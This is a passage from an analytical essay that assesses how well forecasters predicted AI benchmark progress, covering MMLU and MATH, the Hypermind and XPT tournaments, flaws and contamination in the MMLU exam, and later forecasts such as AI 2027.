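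Cotra scored the list on 13 August in Planned Obsolescence (2026). Several AI systems had earned perfect marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July, and a Claude model had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. AI could probably also produce a simple visual novel from a short prompt. The harder mathematics task was to write a paper fit for a top journal. AI agents had by then settled more than a dozen open questions, with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples, but readers doubted that the agents could write up the work unaided. Cotra counted the task as beaten in spirit. But AI was nowhere near able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

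Cotra estimated that, overall, milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. As a rough check, her own probabilities imply that 5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5 of the ten tasks would be achieved by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August at an even pace. About four had been, which is some 30% ahead. But that lead is only one task, and a strict judge could reject both the visual novel and the mathematics paper. Cotra also noted that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to favour AI.

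### Robustness, timelines and safety

The first exception to the pattern was in the original contest, where the best score on CIFAR-10, the test of robustness to doctored pictures, fell short of the crowd's forecast. The crowd of 2021 badly underestimated progress on language models, was close on video and slightly overestimated progress on robustness.

Steinhardt found this worrying because he took the four results as a sign that capabilities were advancing quickly while safety properties lagged behind. He hoped more people would work on safety so it could keep pace. He may well have been right about the gap, but this benchmark is weak evidence for it. The shortfall was 3.8 points, which was within the crowd's interval. Resistance to doctored images is also only one safety property, and a language model's honesty or obedience could improve or worsen independently of it.

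It is also hard to infer timelines from exam scores. Lifland said in 2022 that he had brought his median date for very powerful AI forward to about 2050, partly because the MATH result had changed his intuitions, but he warned against updating too strongly on a few data points. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median date for an "advanced AI" was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046. To qualify, a single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a difficult video game quickly.

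The same group gave the MMLU result only a 7.2% chance. This is some reason to discount its forecast of 2060, because language models' ability to answer expert questions was one of the four requirements. But the group could have been wrong about the exam and right about the other requirements, or right about the date by luck.

Neither the tournament's data nor discussion among the forecasters has settled the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks. This is limited evidence against Cotra's side, because the accuracy scores appear to combine the AI questions with others on subjects such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. They don't show whether the people who did best on AI alone had different views about its future. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger,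 Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed the views of either the specialists or the superforecasters.

In August 2026 Cotra wrote that she would not necessarily raise her probabilities for the most extreme milestones just because the earlier ones had come somewhat sooner than she expected. But she thought society was "profoundly unprepared" for a very rapid acceleration, and she welcomed efforts to build the option of deliberately pacing AI development. The case for preparing early holds even if forecasters are not biased in one direction, because their forecasts can prove very wrong within a year, as they did for MATH.

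## The case that the contest or the exam misled people

Forecasters can miss a score without being wrong about AI in general. The contest's software may have distorted their views, or the contest may have attracted the wrong people. The forecasters may also have understood the technology but misjudged how much companies would spend on it. Or the exam may be so flawed that a high score means little.

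### Hypermind's limits and its prizes

Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter on some questions. Lifland complained about this in his notes on the MMLU question. He later estimated a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the result if he had been free to widen it, and thought the same might be true of the crowd's interval.

A rough calculation suggests he could be right. If the crowd's distribution was bell-shaped, the interval would just have reached 67.5% with a standard deviation (the usual measure of width) of

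(67.5 − 57.1) / 1.645 = 6.3 points.

That width is not absurd for a forecast of an exam nobody had studied for long. For MATH, the same formula gives 22.9 points around a centre of 12.7%, and a bell curve that wide would put more than a quarter of its probability on scores below zero. A looser limit might have fixed the MMLU interval, but it could hardly have fixed the one for MATH.

Allowing a long upper tail would not have corrected the central estimate, because the software didn't force anyone to set it so low. If anything, forecasters who wanted one and couldn't have it had a reason to move their whole distribution up.

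The display of scores may have done more harm. In a comment under *AI forecasting two years in*, someone who took part in both Hypermind's contest and the XPT recalled that Hypermind plotted the current scores, and bet that this lowered ignorant forecasters' predictions. The MMLU record had barely moved since UnifiedQA's score in 2020, so extending that line would have implied almost no progress. The crowd predicted a gain of seven or eight points, which was already more than the line implied.

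The pay was also low. Steinhardt calculated that the prizes averaged about $20 per person for each yearly question. Because the prizes grew over time, the average for June 2022 was lower, at around $8, or a little over $3 if all 146 people in Lifland's count answered. Good forecasters could expect more than the average, but the prizes still gave them little reason to spend an afternoon reading about language models.

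Steinhardt found these complaints plausible, but replied that Lifland and the well-paid Samotsvety group had also underestimated progress, and that the crowd had at least beaten his own expectations. However, the evidence for the first point comes from MATH, and he never wrote down the forecast behind the second. He had no separate check for MMLU, where the limit was most likely to matter.

### Whether one crowd was at fault

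Steinhardt later became more critical of the people he had hired, writing that in retrospect they did not seem very good at AI questions or weren't trying hard enough. In 2023 he ranked Metaculus and himself roughly equal at the top, followed by the XPT's AI experts, then its superforecasters, with Hypermind last.

If that order is right, the 2021 contest may reveal more about Hypermind than about forecasters. But the evidence for the order is thin. Steinhardt cautioned that only two questions had resolved, and even two is a generous count, because both records came from GPT-4. The MATH record belonged to a version that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. Hypermind did rather well on MATH, where its distribution was narrower than Steinhardt's or Metaculus's and the result fell inside it, so its last place comes from MMLU alone.

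The XPT groups are harder to rank because their forecasts were for 2024, so Steinhardt used Metaculus's forecast from August 2023 in place of the result. By that forecast, the MMLU record had a 30% chance of exceeding the experts' 95th percentile and a 50% chance of exceeding the superforecasters'. For MATH, the chances were 15% and 25%. A good forecast should have a figure near 5%, though some of the excess reflects Metaculus's extra year of news. Metaculus also ranked first, which makes it a little awkward to grade the others against its forecast. Still, the later results supported ranking the experts above the superforecasters.

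Some forecasters may have had inside knowledge. The participant who complained about Hypermind's display stayed out of the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's result many months before the public. Others who had learned it may have forecast anyway, and two readers argued in the comments about whether such people should abstain. Inside knowledge would have raised forecasts, so it can't explain why Hypermind's and the superforecasters' were low. It could explain some of the accuracy of the better forecasts, but there is no sign that it does. Metaculus and Steinhardt had their forecasts in place by 17 July 2022, eight months before GPT-4's release.

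The same participant asked whether Hypermind's 2023 forecast still included entries from 2021 that nobody had updated. Such entries would help explain why the median was 72.5% when the published evidence suggested a higher figure.

The bigger difficulty is that Metaculus users made their good MMLU forecast in 2022, after Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM had come out. That forecast doesn't show what they would have predicted in August 2021, when Hypermind's crowd had none of those results. To blame Hypermind's crowd in particular, one would need another group's MMLU forecast from the same summer.

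### Spending and what it buys

Suppose forecasters in 2021 knew exactly how well a model of a given size and cost would do on MMLU, but assumed that laboratories would keep spending about what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3. Their forecasts would have been too low even though they understood the technology, because they misjudged how much companies would spend.

Let C be the compute behind the record score and Ĉ the compute that forecasters expected. Let f(C) be the score that this much compute actually produces, and f̂(C) the score that forecasters thought it would produce. Then the miss splits into two parts:

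f(C) − f̂(Ĉ) = [f(C) − f̂(C)] + [f̂(C) − f̂(Ĉ)].

The first bracket is the error about how compute affects scores, and the second is the error about how much compute companies would use. Separating them requires f̂(C), which means asking forecasters in advance what a model trained with, say, 600 ZFLOPs would score. Steinhardt's contest included two questions about compute, but it asked them separately from the questions about exam scores.

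Chinchilla is the nearest thing to a test. It passed the crowd's forecast for June 2023 with 588 ZFLOPs, only 1.9 times GPT-3's compute. It is hard to believe that the crowd would have forecast 67% if someone had told them in 2021 that the next record would take less than double the compute of a model that scored 43.9%. More likely they would have lowered their estimate. For the early misses, then, most of the error seems to be in the first bracket. (A single training run is not a laboratory's whole budget, and some of the money went on the experiments that taught DeepMind how to train Chinchilla.)

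The spending explanation fits GPT-4 better, because Steinhardt attributed most of its gain on MMLU to scale. It also fits what XPT participants wrote in 2022, when one team expected a shortage of training text to hold models back and thought GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla.

In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar compared the tournament's forecasts with estimates that the research group Epoch AI had based on past trends. The last row of the table shows the factor by which the compute developers need to reach the same performance falls each year.

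| | XPT superforecasters | XPT experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) | $60 million (2023) |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% | 34–91% |
| Yearly gain in training efficiency | 1.2–1.6 times | 1.4–1.7 times | 1.6–4.5 times |

The superforecasters' ranges are entirely below Epoch AI's in both lower rows, and the experts' range overlaps Epoch AI's only slightly in the last row. The comparison is loose because the XPT's growth figures run to 2050, which allows for a long slowdown, and its efficiency question was about classifying images. But efficiency partly determines what a budget can buy, so forecasters who were too low on both rows misjudged more than budgets.

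### Flaws in the exam

MMLU has flaws. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects. The experts asked whether each question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the answer key matched it. The researchers estimate that 6.49% of the exam's questions contain an error. In virology, 57% of the checked questions did, and the answer marked correct for one question about preventing Ebola outbreaks is to send the American army to West Africa. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that the exam doesn't supply.

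Other samples can show a lower rate of flaws. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) matched 373 questions from its own sample with the experts' labels, and only nine of them, or 2.4%, were flawed. Its automatic warning signs caught between two and four of the nine, so an automatic check cannot replace people who know the subject.

These errors mostly lower scores. On the virology questions Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% overall but 91% on the sound ones. If Flan-PaLM did no better than chance on the flawed questions across the exam, its score on the rest would be

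(75.2 − 0.0649 × 25) / 0.9351 = 78.7%.

On that assumption, the faulty questions made Flan-PaLM's score understate its ability by about 3.5 points. In professional law and formal logic, however, Gema and colleagues found that models did as well or better on the flawed questions, which is odd unless the models had memorised the faulty key.

Memorisation is the more serious problem, because it raises scores. The questions came from free online sources, and language models learn from text collected online. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) shows two MMLU questions that appeared in the training data of Meta's Llama models, one with its answer and one without. *MMLU-CF* (2024) describes models that, given only a question, reproduced the exam's answer options word for word.

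How much contamination adds to a score is uncertain. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched for 513 of the MMLU questions, nine per subject, and counted 13.8% as contaminated. It estimates that contamination raised accuracy by 3.0 to 5.4 points, depending on the category. Philosophy had the highest contamination rate, 66.7%, but that is only six of nine questions. A different method tested how six models behaved on the same 513 questions and flagged 72.5% on average, so the measured rate depends heavily on what counts as contamination.

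The problem also varies by model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports the share of test questions leaked in four recent models before their final training. For MMLU, the share was under 0.1% in two models, 0.5% in a third and 6.9% in ERNIE-5.5-Flash. MMLU is far from the worst case by this measure, since 80.1% of GSM8K had leaked in ERNIE-5.5-Flash.

Scores also change when testers reword the questions. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, six models lost an average of 7.0 points on 100 questions when the researchers referred to things indirectly instead of naming them, and 19.8 points in law and in ethics. Some of that loss may have occurred because the new wording was harder to follow. *MMLU-CF* reports a score on its 10,000 rewritten questions well below the 88.0% on the original exam, but its designers also selected questions for difficulty, which may explain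 some of the drop.

The testing procedure can also distort a score. In the human sexuality results that Gema and colleagues collected, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 37% on all the questions and 94% on the sound ones. Faulty questions would have to make up most of the subject to produce that gap, and they don't. The two figures come from different test runs, and one of them probably failed to extract the model's answers correctly.

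None of this excuses a wrong forecast of the score. Steinhardt asked for the best published result on MMLU, wrong answer keys included, and anyone could inspect the questions in 2021. Noticing the errors would have given forecasters a reason to predict a lower score, and considering leaks would have given them a reason to predict a higher one. The contest's rules excluded models trained specifically on MMLU data, so a forecaster could fairly complain if a leak had decided the result. But subtracting the full 5.4 points, an estimate that comes from much later models, would still leave Chinchilla's 67.5% score 5.0 points above the crowd's forecast of 57.1%.

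The flaws do weaken any conclusion about ability. A score of 75.2% doesn't mean that Flan-PaLM could handle three quarters of the problems a lawyer or doctor meets, or even that it would score as well if someone reworded the questions. A forecaster who chose 57% expecting models to remain bad at law could have been right about law even though the number was wrong. That defence is less convincing for the crowd's much larger miss on MATH, where a model has no answer options to guess from.

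### Forecasts that were accurate or too high

If forecasters generally underestimate AI progress, they should also do so outside Steinhardt's contest. The best place to check is a 111-question tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. For each one, he found the percentile of the forecast at which the result landed. If forecasters tend neither to overestimate nor to underestimate progress, those percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. Across all 69 questions, he could not distinguish them from an even spread.

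The even spread combines errors in opposite directions. Metaculus users underestimated progress on benchmarks. They overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers on various AI topics, and perhaps slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the value of technology companies. Prieto doubted that all of these measured AI progress. One set of questions was about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and paper counts over six months may just reflect when conferences are held. Without those questions, the tournament looks more like support for Steinhardt than evidence against him.

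These forecasters were Metaculus users with money at stake, and they did worse than the site's average on questions of this type. That also makes it harder to blame Hypermind or small prizes. Prieto thought the questions might simply be harder.

Before 2021, forecasters may even have overestimated how fast AI would progress. Prieto cites an analysis of 64 resolved AI questions from July 2021, a month before Steinhardt's contest opened, that found weak and inconclusive evidence of this. Someone who knew that record would have had little reason to raise their MMLU forecast.

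More recent forecasts of benchmarks have been closer. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. On FrontierMath they expected 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, which tests open-ended machine learning work, they expected 1.1, where 1 is the level of a human expert, and the result was 1.13. Their forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld were too low.

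Respondents had good arguments for their overestimate. They thought that laboratories would work hard on SWE-bench Verified and that scores usually climb quickly once they start to rise. Epoch AI agreed with most of this and was puzzled that the record hadn't come closer to 90%. Together, the models it had run had solved 87% of the problems, but no single model had solved all of these.

However, the survey's respondents were far from a random sample. They came mainly through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. If a group that bullish forecast benchmarks about right, a more typical group would probably have forecast too low. Yet respondents who expected such machines later than 2030 did about as well as the rest. The group as a whole also underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic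 and xAI, expecting $16 billion when the figure was $30.4 billion.

People who expect very rapid progress have also made forecasts that were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development within a few years, predicted that the SWE-bench Verified record would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a review by the scenario's own publishers, the AI Futures Project, puts progress on the scenario's measurable predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace, or 75% when predictions about compute are given more weight. Revenue was again the exception. OpenAI's was about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion.

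Informal public predictions did worse. *2025 in AI predictions* checks a collection of them and finds that most overestimated AI. One person expected a model to score 75% by the end of the year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, but Gemini 3 Pro's 37.2% was a high score at the time. The compiler points out that the collection is not a fair sample, because people who expect something dramatic are more likely to announce it. Hypermind's forecasters answered a question that somebody else chose, and few had any reason to make a dramatic prediction.
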